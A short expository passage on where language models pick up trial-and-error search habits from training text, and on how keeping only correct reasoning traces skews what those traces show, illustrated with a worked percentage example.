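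Training text does contain some records of search. Programmers discuss failed fixes in public bug reports, and version histories preserve code that they later removed. Students post wrong attempts on forums and receive corrections. In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009, mathematicians worked on open problems in blog comments and left many unsuccessful ideas visible. Some models seem to pick up search habits from such text. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model had these habits before reinforcement learning, but the Llama model lacked them, so exposure doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them.

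Open reasoning models have since added a new source of written search, because anyone can publish their traces or train on them. But developers often keep only the traces that end in a correct answer. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's traces contain a change of approach, and 30 per cent of those succeed, compared with 80 per cent of the rest. Only 20 per cent of the successful traces then contain a change of approach. Every change of approach in these traces is followed by a right answer, although 70 per cent of the original traces that contained one failed.
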